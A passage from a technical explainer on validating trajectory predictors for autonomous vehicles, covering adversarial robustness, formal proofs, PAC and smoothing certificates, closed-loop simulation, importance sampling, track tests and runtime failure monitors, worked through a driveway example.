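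Schumann and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing as a defence, which adds random noise to 20 copies of the input, runs the predictor on each copy and averages the forecasts. In the best case for Trajectron++, with noise added to acceleration and steering during training as well as prediction, the error under attack fell from 4.99 to 0.49 metres, but the error without an attack tripled to 0.38 metres. With four times as much noise, and none in training, the error under attack rose to 10.6 metres. Averaging may also be risky at a driveway, because combining a forecast that a car pulls out with one that it stops predicts a car stopped across the lane.

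A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, but it gives little evidence of how often the error will occur, because real drivers don't choose their movements to fool a network. Engineers need a proof to show that no harmful input exists, since a better search might find one after an attack fails.

### Proofs for small networks

Cheng and colleagues proved a limit on the output of a neural network for motorway driving. Its 84 inputs describe the ego vehicle's speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. They call the network a motion predictor, but it proposes the ego vehicle's own next move, as a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. They required that the mean of this distribution never include a large leftward speed when another vehicle is on the left.

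The proof relies on the structure of the network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs either that sum or zero:

1. Engineers write each neuron as linear equations plus one on/off variable.
2. They describe the permitted inputs as ranges, with a vehicle present on the left.
3. A solver searches for the input that gives the highest speed to the left, discarding whole groups of on/off patterns that cannot beat the best one found so far.
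4. If the highest speed is below the limit, no input in the range can break the requirement.

Cheng and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same data:

| Neurons | Highest speed to the left | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
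| 4 × 60 | Not found | Timed out |

For the largest network, it could be proved only that the sideways speed never exceeds 3 m/s, and the proof took three hours. A vehicle moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a lane in little more than a second, so this limit would hardly prevent a crash.

Passing this check is stronger evidence than any test result, because the check covers every input in the range, including inputs nobody has recorded. The result applies to only one trained network, as the fourfold spread in speeds shows. It also limits only the predicted mean, so the network may still give some probability to a sharp move left. The check doesn't scale, because 4 × 60 neurons already allow 2²⁴⁰ on/off patterns and current predictors are much larger.

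Cheng and colleagues also recommend keeping risky driving out of the training data. That makes sense for a network that proposes the ego vehicle's moves, but a predictor of other road users needs examples of risky driving to forecast it.

More recent proofs cover neural controllers. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car following their rules on a single motorway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and its accompanying simulator. A proof holds for the mathematical model of the road, so such a mismatch can mean that a correct proof doesn't apply to the vehicle.

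### Guarantees that allow a small share of exceptions

TrajPAC, the method from Zhang and colleagues, treats the predictor as a black box, so the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. This approach gives a weaker, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that, with a stated confidence, the requirement holds for all but a small share of the altered inputs. The published tests cover only pedestrians.

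The method checks one recorded scene at a time. The input is eight past positions over 3.2 seconds for the pedestrian and for each neighbour, and every coordinate may shift by up to 3 centimetres. There are two possible requirements. Under "label robustness", the forecast must stay within 1 metre of what the pedestrian really did. Under "pure robustness", it must stay within 0.5 metres of the predictor's own forecast for the unaltered input. Both distances are average displacement errors for the best of 20 paths. The procedure is:

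1. Draw thousands of altered inputs at random from the permitted range, run the predictor on each, and record the distance.
2. Fit a linear formula that estimates the distance from the input coordinates, and find the smallest margin λ such that every sampled distance lies within λ of the formula.
3. Calculate the largest value of the formula over the whole range and add λ. This is easy because a linear formula reaches its maximum at a corner of the range.
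4. If the result is below the limit, answer "yes". If it is above the limit and some input really does break the requirement, answer "no". If it is above the limit but no such input turns up, answer "unknown".

The number of samples K depends on the accepted share of exceptions ε, the accepted chance η that the guarantee is wrong, and the number of input coordinates d:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + d + 1)

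With ε and η both at 1 per cent, a scene with one pedestrian and no neighbours (d = 16) requires 4,322 samples, and one with ten neighbours (d = 176) requires 36,322. To save time, Zhang and colleagues find the most influential coordinates, then refit the formula for those alone, using 12,000 samples for most predictors and 3,000 for MID, which is slower.

They examined 15 pedestrians with each of the four predictors:

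| Predictor | Average error (m) | Close to the truth: yes / no / unknown | Stable: yes / no / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 8 / 4 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 6 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 | 1 / 13 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| MID | 0.30 | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 1 / 1 |

MemoNet and AgentFormer had almost the same average error, but MemoNet passed the test of closeness to the truth 11 times and AgentFormer once. TrajPAC's "no" verdicts are certain because each comes with an input that breaks the limit. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, no attack succeeded where TrajPAC had returned "yes".

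A "yes" means, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of randomly altered versions of one scene break the limit. An attack might find exactly those exceptions. The guarantee also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the range, whereas a real tracker may be off in the same direction for several frames. Three centimetres is also a small error. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 10 centimetres for one pedestrian, the result for MemoNet changed from "yes" to "no".

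Lowering ε to 0.1 per cent makes the guarantee stricter but requires ten times as many samples. *TrajPAC* gives a time of about 20 hours for 10,000 MID samples, so verifying a single pedestrian without neighbours would take three and a half days at this ε.

Randomized smoothing can also provide guarantees. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) derives guaranteed bounds on a smoothed predictor's output, using the mean or the median of the noisy forecasts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the past positions many times and count how often the forecast stays within a limit of the truth. From this they calculate a cautious estimate p of the probability of staying within the limit, and a certified radius:

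R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.3 metres and p is 90 per cent, R is 0.38 metres. R limits the combined shift of all the past positions, so an error spread evenly over eight positions can be about 14 centimetres at each.

The certificate defined in *TrajRS* guarantees only that, for any shift within R, at least half of the noisy copies lead to a forecast within the limit; the rest may exceed it. The certificate applies to the smoothed predictor, so the vehicle has to run that version, not the original. The paper's method picks one of the noisy forecasts instead of averaging them, which avoids the stranded car.

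These certificates are also for pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues apply the same smoothing idea in vehicle experiments, but they measure errors under particular attacks and do not certify a radius.

### A sample requirement for the driveway car

For the driveway, replaying recorded encounters is still the most practical method. The requirement might read as follows, with invented numbers apart from the sample size, which follows from the rule of three:

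| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Situation | A car leaves a driveway at under 2 m/s while the ego vehicle approaches at more than 40 mph |
| Requirement | The predictor is badly wrong in at most one such encounter in 1,000 |
| Badly wrong | The car stops short of the ego vehicle's lane, and "stops" had a probability below 1% in all five forecasts from the last half-second in which braking at 5 m/s² could still have stopped the ego vehicle in time |
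| Test | Replay 2,995 encounters from the verification set, each at a different driveway, in the proportions found in the ODD |
| Pass rule | No encounter is badly wrong, and the Brier score for "stops" is at least 10% lower than that of a constant forecast |

At 20 m/s, a car travels from 50 to 40 metres before the driveway in that half-second. The 1 per cent threshold must match the probability below which the planner ignores a predicted future. The Brier score rules out a predictor that avoids ever being badly wrong by giving every car a 50 per cent chance of stopping.

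A second requirement should cover cars that pull out after the predictor had practically ruled out that they would. The two errors share one allowance, so each test then needs about 6,000 encounters. Replaying the encounters without the map would test how well the predictor tolerates missing inputs, but it would not add independent encounters.

A pass would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that this version of the predictor is within its limit at driveways like those in the sample, but not that the planner leaves enough room when "stops" has a probability of 2 per cent.

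### How a pass can mislead

A team that chooses the error limit after seeing the results can make almost any predictor pass. *TrajRS* could not certify AgentFormer for one pedestrian with a 2-metre limit, but certified a radius of 0.70 metres with a 5-metre limit. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s is on average 3.4 metres from the starting point over the 4.8-second forecast, so a 5-metre limit would accept a forecast that the person stands still. The team should base the limit on the planner's needs, such as the distance between the kerb and the ego vehicle's path, and record it before the first run.

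Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A predictor that fails at exactly the limit of one in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the driveway test by luck. If a team submits 14 such versions, each tested on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent. If the team instead plans for 14 attempts and divides the 5 per cent equally among them, each attempt requires about 5,600 failure-free encounters rather than 2,995.

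Tuning on the verification set is harder to notice, because engineers naturally want to know why a version failed. Once they retrain the predictor on the failed encounters, they need new ones for verification to keep the data sets separate.

Stability can also be mistaken for accuracy. In 27 of TrajPAC's 60 tests, the forecast could end up more than 1 metre from the truth. In 12 of those 27, the method still certified the forecast as stable, so the predictor was consistently wrong. A predictor that gives every car in a driveway a 95 per cent chance of pulling out would pass a stability test at any radius. Engineers should therefore count a stability result only for encounters where the unaltered forecast also met its error limit.

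## Validating the predictor by the driving it produces

A predictor can pass every test on recorded encounters and still make the vehicle drive badly. In a recording, the ego vehicle's path is fixed, so a wrong forecast cannot change how it drives. On the road, the planner acts on the forecast, other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, and the predictor must then forecast their responses. Open-loop testing scores forecasts against a recording, while in closed-loop testing a planner uses the forecasts to drive a real or simulated vehicle, whose actions change what happens next.

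Suppose a recorded vehicle slowed for a car at the end of a driveway, and the car's driver took this as an invitation and pulled out. A predictor that gives "stops" a probability of 90 per cent scores badly on this recording. But if the vehicle had been using that predictor, its planner might have maintained speed and the driver might have waited, an outcome the recording doesn't show.

### The dynamics gap

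Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, called this difference the dynamics gap and measured it. They ran eight predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity forecast to networks such as LaneGCN, in SUMMIT, a simulator with real-world maps and dense mixed traffic. They left out two others that were too slow to steer a vehicle. The training data came from the same simulator, so a difference between simulated and real traffic could not explain a poor result.

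Tran and colleagues paired each predictor with two planners and simulated 50 trips of 50 metres for each combination. RVO avoids collisions by assuming a single expected motion for each road user and ignores uncertainty, while DESPOT plans for several possible outcomes and accounts for how other road users respond. The driving score averages speed, smoothness and safety. The researchers measured safety by how often another road user came within a metre of the vehicle, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

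They then compared two errors with the driving score. Static ADE comes from recorded scenes, and dynamic ADE from the forecasts that the predictor made while it was steering. If lower error always meant better driving, the correlation would be −1. The published figures give the distance from this ideal, as far as one can tell, which implies these correlations:

| Planner | Static ADE and driving score | Dynamic ADE and driving score |
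|---|---|---|
| RVO | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT | +0.65 | −0.51 |

With DESPOT, the predictors with larger errors on recordings tended to produce better driving. Tran and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the disparity to the dynamics gap with RVO and 70 per cent with DESPOT. These shares overlap with those of other causes, since counting several predicted paths instead of one also removed 70 per cent of the disparity with RVO. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could easily be due to chance.

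Run time also mattered, because DESPOT calls the predictor many times for each decision. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity forecast scored 0.75 and LaneGCN 0.64. With thirty times as long to plan, they scored 0.76 and 0.74. A constant-acceleration forecast beat every learned predictor at every speed setting. That result may be due as much to the traffic as to the predictors, since simulated road users may be easier to extrapolate than people. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that simulated road users still differ from real ones.

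Dynamic ADE is useful for diagnosing bad driving. If the vehicle drives badly while dynamic ADE is low, the planner is probably at fault. Measuring dynamic ADE doesn't save a team any work, because it takes the same simulation that already gives the driving score.

### Scoring by scenario and by threat

A better open-loop score would be cheaper than a simulation. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, propose one that changes with the scene. On a quiet motorway the planner mainly needs one accurate path. At a busy junction it needs to know every direction in which a neighbour might go. Their score, ED-Eva, is:

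score = P × GAD − (1 − P) × ADE

A small network estimates P, the probability that the scene is critical, from the recent motion of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. GAD measures how widely the predicted paths spread. At each time step, the software fits a mixture of Gaussians to the predicted positions, combines the Gaussians into one covariance matrix Σ, and takes √(det Σ), which grows with the area of the ellipse that Σ describes. GAD is the average of these values.

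Da and colleagues connected three predictors to one planner and ran them through 9,059 scenes from nuScenes. They correlated each score with the quality of the driving, which again combined safety, comfort and efficiency. A useful score would have a positive correlation:

| Predictor | Negated ADE | GAD alone | ED-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | −0.34 | −0.59 | +0.22 |
| AutoBot | −0.37 | +0.61 | +0.27 |
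| Wayformer | −0.40 | −0.59 | +0.18 |

Only ED-Eva has the right sign for all three, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in driving quality. Its correlation with the collision measure is weaker, between −0.11 and −0.16. The negative figures for ADE mean that the vehicle tended to drive better in scenes with larger forecast errors. A likely reason is that fast traffic produces larger errors in metres and also earns a better efficiency score. Each figure also compares scenes for a single predictor, whereas a team choosing a predictor needs to compare predictors.

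Another weakness of GAD is that it depends on where the predicted paths go and ignores their probabilities, so a predictor that gives the driveway car a 1 per cent chance of stopping may score as well as one that gives it 40 per cent. A predictor could also raise its GAD by adding absurd paths. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to the distance a vehicle could cover at the speed limit.

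FluidTest, the method in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, replaces the formula with human judgement. It judges planners, not predictors. Annotators see the path that a planner chose next to the path that an expert driver took, and decide whether the difference adds a danger. Software agents then assign each danger to one of 32 categories drawn from California's driver handbook, and people review the doubtful cases. These are the results for 151 unusual scenes:

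| Planner | ADE over 5 s (m) | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the smallest displacement error added a threat most often. The categories include clumsy driving and risks that might never lead to a collision, so these figures are not crash rates. Three researchers from the project agreed on 79 per cent of the scenes, and other annotators were less consistent. The selection left out scenes with an obviously uncertain future, so a scene with a car that might either stop or pull out would probably have been excluded. The method can find unsafe plans that average errors do not reveal, but it provides little evidence of how a planner handles an uncertain forecast.

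### Five kinds of test

No open-loop score can replace running the predictor and planner together. Engineers usually start with cheap tests that they can repeat exactly and move towards real traffic:

| Test | Other road users | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the planner steering | Repeat their recorded paths | The effect of changing only the predictor | How others would respond to the change |
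| Reactive simulation | Respond according to a model | Chains of action and reaction | Behaviour that the model lacks |
| Accelerated simulation | Make dangerous moves more often | Crash rates from far fewer runs | Rates more accurate than the traffic model |
| Test track | Dummies follow a script | The real vehicle's sensors, brakes and delays | How people behave |
| Supervised road driving | Real people | Ordinary traffic as it is | Most rare events, and what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over |

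### Replaying the driveway

To see how a new predictor affects the driving, engineers change only the predictor and keep the planner, the vehicle model and the scenes the same. *Closing the Loop* (2025) makes such comparisons for several current predictors and planners with the nuPlan dataset. It includes smaller versions of large networks to test whether the extra accuracy of the large ones improves the driving.

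The same forecast error can cause a crash at one speed but not at another. In the driveway example, with invented numbers, the old predictor predicts with certainty that the car will pull out, so the planner steers right to pass behind it. The car stops when the ego vehicle is 30 metres away, and the old predictor takes 0.4 seconds to change its forecast. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the ego vehicle then has 22 metres left and would need to brake at 9.1 m/s² to stop in time. Its maximum braking is 8 m/s², so it hits the car at about 7 m/s. At 15 m/s (34 mph), it has 24 metres left and can stop by braking at 4.7 m/s².

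The engineers then replay 1,000 recorded encounters at each speed. They pick encounters in which the ego vehicle was close when the car began to edge out, and keep them whether the car stopped or pulled out. Again with invented numbers:

| Ego vehicle's speed | Collisions, old predictor | Collisions, new predictor | Hard braking, old predictor | Hard braking, new predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
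| Above 40 mph | 12 | 4 | 60 | 85 |
| Below 40 mph | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 |

Above 40 mph, the new predictor prevents most of the collisions. Below 40 mph, it prevents none and adds hard braking, so a team that tested only at those speeds would conclude that it is worse. Because the engineers picked close encounters, the counts can be used to compare the two predictors but not to estimate how often these events happen on the road.

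Both predictors faced the same encounters, so only those with different outcomes help to compare them. Suppose the new predictor avoids nine of the old collisions and causes one that the old predictor avoided. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The engineers should study the new collision closely, since it may reveal a fault that the tuning introduced.

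Replay can also estimate the share of badly wrong predictions that end in a crash, which the target depends on. In each encounter where the car stops, the engineers overwrite the forecast with "pulls out, 99 per cent" and count the collisions. If 4 per cent of these runs end in a crash instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the allowed share of badly wrong predictions falls from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000. The artificial errors must last as long as real ones do.

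The weakness of replay is that other road users don't respond to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the software counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The car in the driveway also stops or goes as it did for the recorded vehicle. The result becomes less meaningful as the ego vehicle moves further from its recorded path.

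Some researchers still prefer to test with replayed traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that responsive traffic is essential in training, but that in a test it would mix the ego vehicle's performance with the accuracy of the model that controls the other road users. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) also uses recorded traffic and varies how often the vehicle replans, which can expose errors that build up from step to step and never appear in a single open-loop forecast.

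### Are the simulated drivers realistic?

In reactive simulation, a rule or a learned model controls the other drivers, and how they behave can determine the result at a driveway. If simulated drivers always yield, a vehicle that never slows down has no collisions. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* criticises closed-loop benchmarks for this bias, which lets a planner score well even if it speeds up when it should give way.

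The simulated drivers therefore need their own validation. Engineers can take recorded encounters that were not used to build the driver model, replace the real driver with the simulated one, and run each encounter many times. They then compare how often real and simulated drivers stop, how far out they stop, and how this changes with the ego vehicle's speed and distance. Suppose 60 per cent of real drivers stop when the ego vehicle is three seconds away, but 90 per cent of simulated drivers do. The simulation would then include too few cases where the car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, and would understate that risk.

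The driver model should also be independent of the predictor. If both come from the same network or training data, the simulated drivers will tend to behave as predicted, and the predictor's errors will not show up in the test. A validation report should state which recordings the driver model was compared with and how large the differences were.

### Importance sampling

Even in a simulator, dangerous encounters are rare if the traffic is natural. Importance sampling makes them more frequent and then corrects for it with weights, as a team does when its test set contains too many driveways with hedges. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each crash counts with the weight:

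W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes divided by the number of runs. On average, it equals the natural rate if every crash possible in natural traffic is also possible in the altered simulation.

In the driveway example, suppose one car in 100 starts to pull out and then stops, and the engineers raise this to one in two in simulation. Of 1,000 simulated encounters, 20 end in a crash, all with cars that pull out and stop. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, or four crashes per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, it would take about 50,000 encounters in natural traffic to see 20 crashes.

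*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) omits this correction. Its method trains a simulated pedestrian to walk in ways that make a vehicle break a safe-distance rule, then reports the share of scenarios the vehicle passed. That share depends on how long the pedestrian has been trained, and the pedestrian can move at up to 10 m/s, the pace of a world-class sprinter. The method can uncover failures, but its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the vehicle would pass on any real road.

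### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing q is easy for one car and one manoeuvre. When many vehicles each make a decision ten times a second, the weight is a product of one ratio per decision. If the simulation alters many decisions, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore alter as few decisions as possible. All vehicles drive naturally except the one that poses the greatest danger, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile move at each moment.

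The network learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving higher rewards when the crash estimate varies less. Ordinary training failed because of the curse of rarity, so Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with the full data.

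The table gives the number of test runs needed to estimate a vehicle's crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
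| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that existed only in its software. The natural-traffic figures for the tracks were calculated, because measuring them would have taken 25 million test runs. The speed-up is the reduction in test runs and doesn't include the effort of training the traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked the simulated motorway by also running 234 million episodes of natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the rate for each type of crash agreed with the rate in natural traffic. Because this check compares two simulations, it does not show that the estimated crash rate is right for the real road. That depends on an accurate model of natural driving, which *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic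 and adversarial environment*, the 2021 forerunner of the method, treats as a precondition for unbiased results. In the driveway example, if 2 per cent of real cars stop and the model assumes 1 per cent, the estimate is half the true rate, however many runs the team adds.

A team can apparently reuse trained traffic after changing the software under test. Feng and colleagues tested a second vehicle model in the same environment without retraining the traffic, and the speed-up was still about a thousandfold. But a new predictor might fail in situations that the trained traffic seldom creates, so some natural-traffic runs are worth keeping as a check.

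### Lessons from the test track

Track tests include the real brakes, sensors and processing delays that a simulator lacks. *Testing Predictive Automated Driving Systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a car with predictive software on a track near Paris. In one test, a dummy car moving at 10 km/h cut in front of the test car, which was travelling at 50 km/h. The learned predictor detected the lane change after 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a Kalman filter. Euro NCAP's independent tester at the track reported that this was the only vehicle it had tested that avoided every collision in the hardest version of the test without human help.

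Prediction gave no advantage when a pedestrian dummy stepped out from behind a parked car. The vehicle, travelling at 40 km/h, stopped 3 centimetres short of the dummy because it detected the dummy early and braked hard. Prediction also didn't help with a cyclist dummy, because the cyclist's behaviour didn't need predicting.

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that current track tests suit systems that react at the last second but are of little use for assessing systems that anticipate. The dummies move stiffly in straight lines, usually one at a time on an empty track. They give few of the cues that people give and don't respond to the vehicle. Because the tests are so repeatable, a manufacturer can tune its software to pass them. The researchers recommend changes that include random variation in the dummies' paths, several dummies at once, and aborted manoeuvres, such as a cut-in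 that the other driver breaks off.

The driveway test needs to include aborted manoeuvres. On a track, a dummy car would edge out at a random speed and then either stop at a random point or carry on, so that neither the software nor its developers could learn the outcome in advance. The test vehicle's speed also matters. The tests that Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe ran at 30 to 50 km/h (19 to 31 mph), using the difference in speed to represent motorway traffic, and would have missed a fault like Zoox's that appears only above 40 mph.

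Tests with dummies also can't show whether a driver would yield, so the recommendation is to put real people in a simulator, where they can respond to the automated vehicle without danger. In the driveway scenario, the volunteer should drive the car that is pulling out.

### Choosing a few test cases from many

Track time is expensive, so teams need a short list of test cases. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The pool contained 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes, each described by 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

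The method first picks 118 cases that differ as much as possible from one another, so that unusual ones are included. It then weights each case so that the weighted selection resembles the whole pool. The selection includes all six of the most extreme cases, those beyond the 99.99th percentile.

The vehicle passes or fails each case, and the weighted failures per metre give a crash rate. Dividing this by the human crash rate in the same study, about 2.7 per million miles, gives a "scaling risk". A scaling risk of 2 means the vehicle crashes twice as often as human drivers. Qian and colleagues demonstrated the measure on assumed failures, not on a tested vehicle. With five failures out of 118 cases, the scaling risk ranged from almost zero to about 14 depending on which cases the vehicle failed, because failing a common kind of case raises the risk far more than failing a rare one.

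The human drivers, scored on the same 118 cases as a check, should get 1. They got 1.18, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.44 to 3.14. An interval this wide can't distinguish a vehicle that is twice as dangerous as a human from one that is twice as safe. The published interval also uses the logarithm of the scaling risk, so it is undefined for a vehicle that passes every case.

A list of 118 cases chosen from all driving might include one driveway encounter or none. It suits a broad check of the whole vehicle, but the team still needs its own set of driveway cases to test the predictor's known weakness.

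### Supervised driving on the road

On public roads the other road users are real, so their behavior needs no validation, but a test fleet meets too few cars pulling out of driveways by chance to validate the predictor.

When the safety driver takes over, for example because a car has edged out, engineers also can't observe whether the planner would have braked in time. They can rebuild the scene in simulation from the moment of the takeover and let the software continue, but the result again depends on how the other car behaves in the simulation. Feng and colleagues compared California's 2021 takeover rate, about 20 per million miles, with a human crash rate of about 1.9 per million miles, but the two rates don't measure the same thing because many takeovers would not have ended in a crash.

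The choice of roads also affects the result. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, Feng Guo, one of the researchers behind the 118 test cases, warns of selection bias because companies pick safe surroundings for their first deployments. A fleet that avoids fast roads lined with driveways may have an excellent record that provides no evidence of how it would handle the driveway scenario.

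### When one network does everything

End-to-end networks plan a path directly from sensor data and may forecast other road users only as an auxiliary training task, or not at all. Engineers then have no separate predictor to swap. Without forecasts, they also have no probabilities to calibrate or predicted regions to check for coverage.

A network's planned path may not depend on its auxiliary forecast. The network can then correctly forecast that a car in a driveway will stop and still steer as if the car were pulling out. Engineers can test for this by changing the forecast inside the network and seeing whether the path changes. If the path stays the same, the forecast may help to explain a failure but can't support a claim that the driving is safe.

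The evidence therefore has to come from closed-loop driving tests, which are harder to build than open-loop ones. A network that takes in camera images needs new images whenever the vehicle leaves its recorded path. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, has both real and simulated scenes, but its closed-loop tests were possible only in the CARLA simulator, because recorded sensor data doesn't change in response to the vehicle's actions. Two end-to-end planners had nearly equal overall scores in CARLA, differing by 0.02, but one made more progress by driving more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. Open-loop replay could not have shown this difference, because the recording fixes the vehicle's progress.

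Tests published in 2026 commonly combine open-loop scores with driving in CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop results for eight planners, using published scores from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The overall scores ranked the planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some planners changed places. NAVSIM's progress measure correlated at 0.83 with the closed-loop score. Its collision measure correlated at only 0.45, which could be chance with eight planners.

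The closed-loop score penalises slow driving and running out of time, so cautious planners lose points. The low figure for collisions therefore doesn't show that avoiding them is unimportant. A team validating for safety should look at collisions separately from the combined score.

Another approach adds a checking layer to the network. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) addresses the problem that planning errors accumulate because each action changes the next observation. The method leaves the trained planner unchanged, refines its path, checks geometrically whether the path is feasible, and can intervene while the vehicle follows it. Such a layer is small enough to have its own specification. But to rule out a collision two seconds ahead, any such check has to assume where other vehicles will be by then, and that assumption is itself a prediction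 that needs validating.

Engineers can run the driveway test the same way on an end-to-end vehicle, putting the old and new networks through the same encounters above and below 40 mph and comparing collisions and hard braking. If the new network still hits a stopped car, the engineers can't tell from these counts whether it predicted that the car would move or detected the danger and planned a poor path. To find out, they have to vary the scene, for instance by making the car stop earlier or farther from the lane, and see when the network's planned path begins to change.

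## Watching the predictor after release

Tests before release cover only scenarios that someone has recorded, scripted or generated. Even if a test fleet never met a type of scenario in 3 million miles, a commercial fleet driving 4 million miles a month could meet it about once a week. Traffic also changes after release. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, note that training networks to cope better with unfamiliar input gives no guarantee against "unknown unknowns".

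Statistical guarantees also have exceptions. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system certified as safe with 99 per cent probability may at any moment be in one of the remaining 1 per cent of drives. Manufacturers therefore add runtime monitors, programs that check the predictor while the vehicle drives, and have engineers study the situations the fleet encounters.

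### Alarms for errors that affect the plan

Predictors make many errors about road users who pose no threat. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that ignores these. If a car turns when the predictor expected it to stay in its lane, the monitor raises an alarm only if the car turns towards the ego vehicle's path. It works in four steps:

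1. The predictor draws M possible futures for each nearby road user, which the planner usually needs anyway.
2. The planner's cost function scores the ego vehicle's plan against each future at each time step. The cost rises as gaps and times to collision shrink.
3. When that time arrives, the monitor calculates the cost of what really happened.
4. If this is at least as high as nearly all of the M predicted costs, the monitor raises an alarm and identifies the road user.

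Suppose M is 59 and the monitor raises an alarm only when the real cost is at least as high as all 59 predicted costs. If the real cost is outside the worst 5 per cent of the predicted distribution, the chance of an alarm is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The bounds on false alarms and missed failures always add up to 100 per cent, so this setting guarantees almost nothing about misses.

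Farid and colleagues tested the monitor with the predictor Trajectron++ in 260 nuPlan scenarios. They labelled 2,568 forecasts by eye and judged 3.5 per cent of them harmfully wrong. These are the results for each detector at its best threshold:

| Alarm condition | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost far above the predicted costs | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Time to collision below a limit | 13.7% | 17.3% |
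| Collision possible if the other driver tried to cause one | 7.2% | 23.7% |
| Real movement improbable under the forecast | 24.5% | 45.9% |

The last detector, which ignores the ego vehicle's plan, did worst. All four results look somewhat better than they should because the thresholds were set on the same forecasts used for testing. When Farid and colleagues set their monitor's threshold from theory alone, aiming to miss at most 5 per cent of failures, it missed 13.9 per cent. The people labelling the forecasts counted a wider range of errors as harmful than those in the worst 5 per cent of predicted costs.

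A false-alarm rate of 8.4 per cent is high when failures are rare. If the driveway predictor is badly wrong in one encounter in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 92 genuine alarms and 8,400 false ones in 100,000 encounters. The vehicle can't brake hard at every alarm, and Farid and colleagues did not test any response to the alarms.

The monitor also has little time to react. In the invented replay example, the car stops when the ego vehicle is 30 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within a quarter of a second. If the predictor had the car creeping on at 2 m/s, the monitor would have to react to a prediction error of only half a metre.

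### Estimating the predictor's own error

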